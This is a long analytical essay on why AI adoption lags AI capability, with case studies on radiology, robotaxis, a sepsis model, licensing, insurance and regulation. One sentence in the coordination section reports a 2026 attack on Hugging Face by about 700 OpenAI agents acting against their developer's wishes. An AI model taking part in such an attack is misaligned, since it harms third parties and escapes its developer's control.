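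The level of AI companies' revenue is weaker evidence of how much work AI does than the growth of that revenue. If AI does $100 worth of work for $1 and competition keeps the price there, AI companies could take over much of office work and still earn only a hundredth of the wages once paid for it.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, puts more of the blame on organisations. He wrote in *Making AI Work* (Mollick, 2025) that AI could do many hours of analytical work in a few minutes but that companies weren't capturing the gains. In a later talk, summarised by the AI coaching company Valence, he called the transition a problem of incentives and organisational design rather than of installing software. In *AI #146*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly attributes much of the slow growth in AI's usefulness to a "skill issue" and to people being slow to adjust.

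Mollick's view suggests one way in which adopting AI differs from hiring a person. A new accountant joins a company that already has a manager for her, a job description and colleagues who know what to ask her. Companies have no such arrangements for an AI that can do a third of everyone's job. Someone must decide which third to hand over and what people should do with the time they save. The employees who know most about this may keep quiet if they think their jobs are at risk.

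That seems right for AI that can do part of a job, but it is less convincing for AI that could do a whole job, because a firm could use it to fill a vacancy much as it would hire a person. So Patel may be right that a fully human-like AI would spread quickly, but wrong that missing capabilities explain most of the delay today. By 1901, electric motors could already do what factories needed, yet most manufacturers waited to adopt them.

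Mollick's side and Patel disagree partly about how to describe the fact that much of what employees know is unwritten. Mollick's side sees an organisational problem, which a company can reduce by recording how it works. Patel sees a missing AI capability, because a new employee picks up the same knowledge without anyone writing it down. They would still make different predictions, since a company that waits for AI to gain this capability has little reason to write anything down.

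Patel's view of today's models has not changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he now expects advanced AI much sooner. In December 2025 he expected AGI in the next decade or two and found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without human-like learning would discover how to build it. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, because progress in AI research is easy to measure and AI could therefore become good at it first. His explanation for low use is compatible with either forecast, so it is little help in predicting when the missing capability will arrive.

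### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence*, the working paper behind their essay, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) also think a capability is missing, but they think it is coordination, which is how well an agent works with others. They distinguish this from competence, which is how well an agent does tasks such as coding or writing. Almost all benchmarks measure competence.

In one example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers have the opposite scores. Firms need both skills, and the weaker one holds them back. The model therefore scores a person or team by the harmonic mean, 2/(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the average scores in the two skills. A coder or a writer working alone gets 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A coder and a writer together average 5 in each skill and get 5. An AI that scored 2 for both skills would get 2, which is higher than either person's score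 alone but much lower than the team's.

Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. In the example, a firm with m workers, competence L and average coordination c produces the following amount per worker:

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term grows as workers specialise, but soon levels off. If c is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because people spend more of their time keeping up with each other. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers. That is 6 when c is 0.75, between 16 and 17 when it is 0.90, and 174 when it is 0.99. Once c reaches 1, a bigger firm always produces more per worker. Higher competence makes a firm more productive at every size but doesn't change the best size.

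The paper describes four kinds of AI and works out the consequences for 14 people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but help others work together.

| Kind of AI | Task skills | Coordination | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the human average | At least the human average, but below 1 | Everyone keeps a job, but wages fall |
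| Supercompetent | Above every human | Not above 1 | AI firms still work best with about seven copies, and coordinators earn more than coders and writers |
| Supercooperative | Not above the best humans | Above 1 | One giant AI firm supplies the large market, and some coordinators lose their jobs |
| Superintelligence | Above every human | Above 1 | Coordinators lose their jobs, while coders and writers still work in a small market |

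In the example, minimal AGI cuts coders' and writers' pay from 4.15 to 2.90, or by 30 per cent, and coordinators' pay from 2.41 to 1.30. People earn well when their skills are scarce, but AI copies cost only the computing power to run them, so they lower the price of what everyone produces. People still keep working as long as they earn more than the 0.25 they could get by staying out of these firms. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

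That order depends on the assumptions. When the researchers raise the value of staying out from 0.25 to 1, in one case a firm gradually replaces all its coders and writers with AI while wages stay the same, because pay cannot fall any further. Real employers also rarely cut pay, so they might respond to cheaper AI by hiring fewer people. The Danish study found no effect on wages by the end of 2024, but the chatbots it studied were much less capable than any of the four kinds of AI.

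The evidence that AI agents coordinate badly is fairly strong but slightly dated. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which multi-agent systems failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and other work in which adding agents reduced performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 per cent. They also count the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part, as a coordination failure. The attack could equally be evidence that agents had become rather good at working together, even if they weren't doing what their developer wanted.

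新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes a test of 100 people in six subjects. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs. According to the report, a person's score in one subject hardly predicted their score in another, which is surprising because scores on different mental tests usually rise and fall together.

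The model assumes that firms reorganise without delay once doing so is profitable, so transformation in it can be slow only because AI has not crossed a threshold. It therefore can't show how much of today's delay comes from habit, inaccessible data or the value of waiting, and the researchers say their scenarios are not forecasts.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different things, and companies or researchers could test several of them.

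| Test | If organisations are the obstacle | If a capability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A better model replaces the old one and nothing else changes | Use hardly changes | Use rises within weeks, on the tasks the new model does better |
| New firms and old firms use the same model | New firms use it for much more of their work | Both stop at about the same tasks |
| A human contractor gets only the files and instructions that the AI gets | The contractor struggles too | The contractor learns the job and the AI doesn't |

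The first test is hard to run because a new model usually arrives with publicity, new features and a different price. Firms that have been waiting for the release may also commit all at once, which would look like the effect of a new capability. The best evidence would come from software whose supplier changes the underlying model but keeps the price and interface the same. If the new model is much better at spreadsheets but no better at drafting letters, the change in use for letters shows how much use for spreadsheets would have changed without the improvement.

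Use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models took off only when OpenAI made the switch to them automatic. GPT-5 was released at the same time and may explain some of the increase, but the automatic switch clearly mattered.

Evidence on the second test comes from OpenAI. According to *Twilight of the Chatbots*, a blog post on Mollick's research there, a quarter of staff run four or more agents a week, and use has spread evenly across engineering, legal and human resources. If OpenAI's lawyers can use agents this heavily, missing capabilities can't be the only reason that other companies' lawyers don't. But OpenAI is an unusual case because it is built around AI, and Mollick notes that nobody has independently replicated the data. New companies in ordinary industries would be a better test because they have no old system to protect, as they were for electric motors.

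Programming is the most successful use of AI so far, but it is weak evidence on whether adoption elsewhere is slow because of AI's limits or because of how firms work. Programmers work with text that is already on a computer, and they can test whether the result works. That makes programming easy for AI companies to train models on, as Patel would stress, and also easy for an organisation to hand over to AI and check.

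The contractor test addresses the dispute most directly, and a company could run it cheaply. The company would give a qualified outsider and an AI agent the same files and written feedback, with no access to colleagues, and compare their work in the first and sixth weeks. If both did badly throughout, the company would need to write more down or open up its data. If the outsider improved while the agent repeated its early mistakes, the agent would lack the capability that Patel says is missing.

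Epoch AI's trial in November comes closest to such a test so far. The models did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee, and reluctance to change is an unlikely explanation, because Epoch studies AI and had strong reasons to make the models work. However, its researchers did not give a human newcomer the same materials, so the models could have failed partly because they lacked knowledge that only Epoch's staff had.

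## Delays from regulation, licensing, liability and public acceptance

In some occupations, an organisation with a working AI system may be unable to use it because the law requires a human signature or an insurer refuses to cover what the system does. Radiology and driving are the best-documented cases. Both had striking demonstrations years ago, and the dates of regulators' decisions help researchers estimate how much of each delay came from rules and how much from technology that wasn't ready.

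### Radiology

American radiologists quickly adopted an early kind of AI, and this turned out to be a mistake. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying an extra $7 per screening mammogram for it in 2001. By 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74 per cent of mammograms. Electric motors took more than 40 years to reach a similar share of factory power.

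Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, cites a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics using software to help read the scans did 20 per cent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without them caught 68 per cent. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt was clean. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software's use in 2018.

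By then neural networks had revived the idea. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He added advice about jobs to this forecast about capability, saying that people should stop training new radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he has since clarified that he meant only image analysis.

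The forecast soon seemed to be coming true. *CheXNet* (2017) described a network, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, that detected pneumonia with a higher F1 score than the average of four radiologists. The F1 score combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive calls that are correct.

But a model that did well on one set of images might not work in another hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested similar networks across three hospital systems. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5. HealthManagement reports an AUC of 0.802 on new images from the system where the model was trained, 0.717 at the National Institutes of Health and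 0.756 in Indiana. The drop in Indiana could be due to chance, since the result's margin of error includes 0.802, but the drop at the National Institutes of Health is too large to be explained that way.

The FDA has allowed AI into radiology. By the end of 2025 it had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 1,094 of them for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Nearly all of the radiology devices help a doctor who still reads the scan. Most look for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. One 2024 estimate put the share of radiologists using any AI at 48 per cent.

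Payment has been harder to get than authorisation. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, so a hospital that let software read alone would not be paid. Hospitals can sometimes charge separately for AI that assists the doctor, but Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* that Medicare accepted only 32 per cent of radiologists' 53,586 claims for AI services in 2023. The study's totals imply that Medicare had accepted about 78 per cent over the previous four years. The researchers could not tell why Medicare rejected the claims. Over the whole period from 2018, 91 per cent of the accepted claims were for one service, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan.

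That service is one of only two newer uses of imaging AI with a full billing code. The main reason, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind*, is that most vendors have not run clinical studies showing that patients benefit. Tools that find fractures or lung nodules may never get a code, because insurers already pay radiologists for that work. The payment rule holds back some AI that may be useful, but after the $7 mammograms it is easy to see why Medicare wants evidence first.

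Good evidence now supports using AI in some breast screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent and increased the number of cancers found by 29 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which suggest that the earlier reading missed something. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the standard two readers, so AI was at least no worse.

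On 2 September 2026 the German company Vara announced European certification for software that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. About 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, but the software clears only those it classifies as clearly normal. If the software's performance at a site moves outside set limits, a monitoring system returns that site to full human reading. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the product immediately.

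The Swedish trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, so AI from those years could already take over much of the reading. Certification for AI to work alone came about four years later. Rules and the collection of evidence probably account for most of that wait, but not all, because the Swedish software always worked with at least one radiologist. Vara says the algorithm's performance was not the main obstacle. Some of the wait was unavoidable, since researchers cannot count the cancers that appear between two screenings until the second is due.

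For radiology as a whole, the limits of the technology explain more of the delay. No system has been able to read everything a radiologist reads. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), no general-purpose model passed a single sheet of a mock British radiology exam. Harrison.ai sells a competing system, and for part of the exam it set a pass mark well above the one its human experts suggested, but other studies also found shortcomings. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three radiologists were more accurate than every system tested. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) gave seven leading systems 32 real cases chosen to be difficult and found that they stop reading an image at the first finding.

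The number of practising radiologists in the United States rose by 12 per cent between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, and hospitals offered 1,449 training places in 2025, a third more than in 2010, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025. Demand for scans has grown. A 2012 study of three hospitals also found that radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If AI cut that work by 44 per cent, as it did in Sweden, it would free about 16 per cent of their time. A reader of Mousa's article objected that the average includes teaching and surgical procedures that many radiologists don't do, so those who mostly read scans could save much more time.

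### Driverless cars

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course in a race run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| October 2015 | A blind man, Steve Mahan, rides alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car |
| October 2018 | California gives Waymo, formerly Google's project, a permit to test on public roads with nobody at the wheel |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens a paid driverless service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona |
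| November 2022 | California lets Waymo carry the public in driverless cars, but not charge for it |
| August 2023 | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco |
| September 2026 | Waymo serves 14 cities and gives 1.53 million rides in California in a month |

The first paid service opened 15 years after the desert race. Regulation can explain little of that gap, because Arizona welcomed the companies and had nothing like California's permit system, so Waymo could have opened there as soon as it trusted its cars. The 2015 ride in Austin shows that the capability existed in the narrow sense of one documented success, but making the cars dependable enough to sell rides in a few quiet suburbs took another five years.

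The need for safety slowed the development of driverless cars even where the law did not. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare driving with board games. A chess program can play itself millions of times in a few hours, and its mistakes harm no one. A driverless car also improves with experience, but its developer can safely put it in harder conditions only after it has done well in easier ones.

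California's rules had a more measurable effect. For nine months, from November 2022 to August 2023, Waymo could carry members of the public without a driver but could not charge them. Paid service began in San Francisco almost three years after it began in Phoenix, so California's rules could have delayed it by at most that long. The actual delay from the rules was probably much shorter, because San Francisco is harder to drive in than a Phoenix suburb.

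Some companies lost their permits after accidents, but the industry continued. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later, but Waymo opened its paid service in the same area in 2020.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the agency believed Cruise had misrepresented what happened. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits throughout, so the suspension slowed the spread of driverless cars mainly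 by removing a competitor.

Regulatory approval still limits deployment in some places. In August 2026 California let Waymo expand from five counties to 18, including San Diego. Waymo began opening its San Diego service to the public on 2 September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and by 14 October anyone in the city could hail a car, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). General service came only two months after approval, so the company must have been nearly ready. But Denver and Tampa, where other states' rules apply, opened on the same day as San Diego, so Waymo's own schedule may have mattered as much as the approval.

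Waymo gave 50 per cent more rides in California in September than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Rides had dipped in July and August, which coincided with Waymo's own decision to keep its cars off freeways for more than two months. Its remote staff still had to help a stopped car about four times per 100 rides. Regulators could not remove these technical limits by issuing another permit.

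### A sepsis alarm that needed more testing

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can kill within hours. The medical records company Epic sold hospitals a tool that calculated each patient's risk and alerted staff. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tried it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. They found 0.63. For every 1,000 stays, their results work out roughly as follows:

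| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient develops sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| Patient does not | 158 | 772 | 930 |

The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alarms were false. Staff who answer that many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain part of the failure. One input used to train the model was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In effect, the model had learned to predict sepsis when a doctor had already noticed it. This made it look accurate on old records, but it was of little use to staff who needed a warning beforehand.

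The Michigan researchers tested the tool on less than a year of records that the hospital already had. A rule requiring such a test would have delayed the tool by perhaps only a year and kept a poor product off the wards, but no such rule applied. The FDA reviews some algorithms that diagnose or treat disease, but Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that the agency's authority does not cover many programs that support doctors' decisions.

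### How an obstacle changes the adoption curve

The logistic curve that describes how technologies spread depends on a midpoint, a ceiling and a speed. Waiting for approval moves the midpoint later. Licensing lowers the ceiling because it reserves some work for people, however good AI becomes. Bans also lower the ceiling for as long as they last. Uncertain liability mostly reduces the speed, because each organisation has to negotiate its own insurance and contracts.

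To calculate the effects in a hypothetical case, suppose that without obstacles AI would do 10 per cent of an occupation's work by mid 2027 and half of it by 2032, with an eventual ceiling of 100 per cent. That implies a κ of about 0.5, the speed at which British firms have been adopting AI.

| Obstacle | Change to the curve | AI does half the work in |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2032 |
| Approval takes two years | Midpoint two years later | 2034 |
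| The law reserves 40% of the work for people | Ceiling of 60% | 2035 |
| Liability halves the speed after mid 2027 | κ of 0.25 | 2036 |
| Bans cover a tenth of the work | Ceiling of 90% | 2032 |

In the licensing row, AI can do at most 60 per cent of the work, and it reaches 50 per cent ln(50/10)/0.5, or about 3.2, years after the midpoint. If the law reserved more than half of the work for people, AI would never do half of it. Approval delays AI less than licensing or liability does in this example, although it gets most of the attention in arguments about regulation.

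### Approval before sale

The FDA has a lighter and a stricter route for authorising medical software. A company whose tool assists a doctor usually has to show only that the tool performs about as well as one already on the market. If the tool will work without a doctor, the company must also prove that the tool rejects any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred one. By the end of 2025, the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 1,376 of them through the lighter route, according to AuntMinnie.

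The FDA aims to complete its review within 90 days on the lighter route and within 150 days on the route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, not counting the time a company takes to answer its questions. Gathering the evidence takes far longer. A careful hospital would want much of that evidence even if the law didn't require it, so the law causes only part of the delay.

A fixed delay matters more when the technology is changing quickly. If review takes a year, doctors use AI that is at least a year behind the best available, and retraining a model has traditionally required a new application. Stanford Medicine points out that developers can update a sepsis algorithm weekly and a generative model daily, so by the time a conventional trial ends, the version it tested may no longer exist. In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance that lets companies get a plan for future updates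 approved in advance. That should help with routine retraining, but not with replacing a model with a completely different one.

The FDA can also speed up its own reviews. In November 2026 it gave "breakthrough" status to software that drafts radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The status gives the company closer contact with reviewers and a faster decision, but the company still can't sell the product in the United States without authorisation.

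The European Union has postponed the main requirements of its AI Act, which are risk management, good documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems. These rules were due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) reports that the dates are now 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months.

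The postponement probably speeds up deployment a little, but companies that want to sell recruitment AI still have to design it for rules that will apply within a year. Companies may also prepare long before a deadline. Vara, for example, cites the Act's human oversight requirement as one of the two problems it had to solve, and it met that requirement nearly two years before the later date.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the regulators' difficulty an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may be harmed in the meantime. The history of breast screening suggests that approval alone doesn't resolve the dilemma. The FDA approved the 1998 software after it seemed to help in trials, and its failure became clear only when researchers studied clinics that used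 it every day.

### Work reserved for licensed people

Licensing laws restrict who may do certain work, such as prescribing drugs or representing clients in court. Better AI does not remove the restriction, but it can reduce the licensed person's part to a brief check and a signature. That step still costs money and limits how much work one licensed person can supervise.

In January 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for limited trials, announced a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD medicines and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the AI can renew prescriptions in that class by itself.

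Renewing a prescription is much easier than writing the first one, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and the patient has already taken the drug. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of whether AI could replace a family doctor. But it does show that someone has the authority to waive the rule, and the supposed lack of that authority is a common excuse for delay.

In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing psychotherapy or making treatment decisions, though licensed therapists can still use it for administrative work. A company could face fines in Illinois for a product that another state welcomes as an experiment.

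In 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority extended its existing licensing system to an AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The AI is not allowed to suggest case law, where language models are prone to invent references, and named solicitors remain responsible for whatever it produces. Many of these debts are too small to justify hiring a lawyer, so the firm may mostly do work that nobody was doing before.

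Some attempts to do without lawyers failed because the product was poor. The American company DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission found that the company never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and in February 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000. The legal profession's monopoly was not to blame for that product's failure, although it might well have stopped a better one.

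### Liability and insurance

When a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue, and the radiologist's insurer normally pays. If software misses it, the hospital, the doctor who relied on the software and the company that made it may all argue that someone else is responsible. A hospital that cannot predict who will pay has a good reason to keep a doctor in charge, even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

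Insurers may also be wary of AI because a single fault can cause many claims at once. Suppose each of 1,000 radiologists has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million claim this year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million, because the mistakes are independent. Now suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same software, with a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault that causes a $1 million claim at every hospital. The expected cost is still $10 million, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion bill. An insurer would have to hold far more money in reserve, and might prefer not to offer cover at all.

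Many insurers have chosen to limit or exclude coverage of AI. According to Works in Progress, malpractice policies now often cover only readings of medical images that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley offers a clause it calls an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The practice is spreading beyond medicine. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business coverage.

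Rules and contracts can remove the obstacle of uncertain liability by settling in advance who pays for an AI system's mistakes. Digital Diagnostics sells a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and the FDA has cleared it to work without a doctor. The company promises to compensate clinics for the system's mistakes if they use it exactly as the label says, which means only on adults not already diagnosed with such damage and only with photographs of sufficient quality. A clinic that follows the label therefore faces little risk from lawsuits. Doctronic likewise obtained malpractice insurance for its AI before the Utah pilot began.

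British law takes a similar approach to cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an approved car drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way it drove. A 2018 act makes the insurer pay injured people first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act adds an approval process, so it may delay the first cars. After that it should speed up sales, because few people would buy a self-driving car if they could be prosecuted for how it drove.

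Robotaxis avoided much of this problem because the operating company owns the cars, controls the software and handles the claims. That may be one reason passengers could ride in a driverless taxi before they could buy a driverless car.

A revised EU directive on defective products applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by defective AI can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. This could speed adoption, because hospitals and other buyers will know that the manufacturer is liable, or slow it, because manufacturers may raise their prices or keep risky products out of Europe. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, so cases that the directive doesn't cover fall under the differing laws of the 27 member states.

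### Public opposition

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI in September 2026 (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages. These decisions prevent deployment in classrooms, but students can still use chatbots at home, so surveys of young people could show AI use rising in both cities.

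Opposition to data centres affects AI less directly. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres almost every time, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Their objections included electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which are unrelated to whether AI works.

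A local vote doesn't stop anyone nearby from using AI. The developer can look for another site, perhaps in the next county, and mainly loses time. If enough places refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive, which would delay AI becoming cheaper than human workers. Forty-one measures are too few to show that this is happening nationally.

Improving the technology can do little about such objections. A better chatbot might persuade a school district to lift its ban, but it would not make a data centre quieter or reduce a household's electricity bill. Opposition can also grow as AI spreads, whereas most other obstacles become easier to overcome with experience. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse, malfunctions and disruption can erode trust and slow adoption. If so, careful early rules might lead to wider use later.

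Political opposition is also harder to forecast than a regulator's timetable. The FDA publishes its target for a decision, but a moratorium lasts until officials decide to end it, and a single accident can prompt a new one.

### Where the rules don't reach

Machines make 94 per cent of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram, according to Works in Progress. Moderators, like radiologists, spend much of their time judging images, but they need no licence, and a wrong decision seldom leads to a lawsuit. Moderation is also easier, and mistakes matter less, so regulation alone doesn't explain why it is more automated than radiology.

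Rules can differ greatly within one field. The FDA had authorised no AI device through its psychiatry panel by the end of 2025, yet Stanford Medicine notes that a mental health chatbot can reach millions of people without proof that it is safe or accurate. A developer can often avoid the approval process by describing a product as a wellness app. Strict rules for one product may therefore lead people to use a less regulated substitute instead of waiting.

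Most rules also apply to what a company sells or how it treats the public. They have much less effect on AI that a developer uses in its own research. Medical licensing, for example, does not apply when a laboratory automates its programming. When developers hold back a model, they mostly do so by choice. According to Bengio and colleagues, most efforts to manage the risks of the most capable AI remain voluntary, although a few governments have started to make some of them legal requirements.

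In some countries more than half of the population uses AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent. Few of the poorer countries have stricter AI laws than the EU, so income, internet access and language, rather than regulation, must explain most of the gap.

Mammography may soon offer a cleaner comparison, because European law now allows AI to clear some normal scans alone, while Medicare still requires a physician's final read. More than 60 per cent of Germany's screening programme already uses Vara's software to assist radiologists, so many of its clinics could let AI clear those scans without installing a new system. If they do so within a few years and American clinics with equally good software don't, the American rules will be the most likely cause. If German clinics keep two human readers for every scan, the cause must be something other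 than a lack of certification, such as screening guidelines, professional caution or doubts about the software.

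## Whether more capable AI would spread faster

The delays described so far involve electric motors, computers and AI systems that need people to fit them into a job. An AI that could fit itself into a job might spread much faster. Nobody has deployed such a system, so the evidence is mostly argument, plus a few predictions now old enough to check.

The debate centers on two publications from April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project described a future in which AI takes over AI research within about two years and soon becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost any mental task.

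### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still consider it important. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Their argument is about what has to happen before those capabilities change anything.

Safety concerns slow the use of AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old methods, although far more sophisticated ones existed. A major reason, they argue, is that complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used.

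Organisations also change slowly where mistakes do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Personal computers had reached 20 per cent of adults after three years, which made AI look much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account and that the comparison leaves out how much people used them. They think AI may have spread more slowly than personal computers, depending on the measure.

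AI can learn some things only from real use. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and privacy rules limit what it can share, so AI may have to learn the work separately in each industry or even each company. Discoveries in medicine or economic policy require experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

Each round of improvement therefore has to wait for people to use the previous version, and people put off using it until it improves. With past technologies, this loop took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI research sped up without limit.

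This is why they say that AGI "is not a milestone". They argue that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans. *AGI is not a milestone* adds that OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than a property of the system. However clever an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society won't let it run large experiments on patients. They do accept that self-improving AI could cause some sudden changes, even if wide use came more slowly.

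### The case for a much shorter delay

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply published by the AI Futures Project later in 2025, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and staff training to buy a sepsis alarm, while a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion needs only a phone. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

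These figures show that institutions no longer control when their staff start using AI, but they are weak evidence that work is changing quickly. The 76 per cent is far above the roughly 12 per cent who sought second opinions in the American Medical Association's survey, so the two surveys must have reached different doctors or counted different things. And most American firms that use AI have changed nothing else about their business.

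The AI Futures Project also objects to measuring AI use by hours, citing the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025. The rates made little mathematical sense, but they matched what four popular AI models suggested when people asked them how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI. If an official did use it, a few minutes with a chatbot affected world trade but would hardly show up in a survey of working time.

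The AI Futures Project thinks three groups of users matter most: AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies are lightly regulated and good at using AI, so the usual obstacles hardly apply to them. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, over a year earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted.

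Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude the military from their case for slow adoption, which leaves a gap in it. A government that fears a rival's AI may exempt its own AI from the usual testing and hesitate to restrict the civilian companies that supply it. But military competition would not necessarily speed up adoption elsewhere, and a country's hospitals and insurers could work much as before even if its army used AI in every headquarters.

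### AI as its own installer

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a more general argument for fast diffusion, that highly capable AI could solve its own deployment problems. At an insurance company, for example, it might read ten years of claims, work out the unwritten rules that staff follow, write software to connect the company's old systems and test the result. Consultants and programmers can take years to do this.

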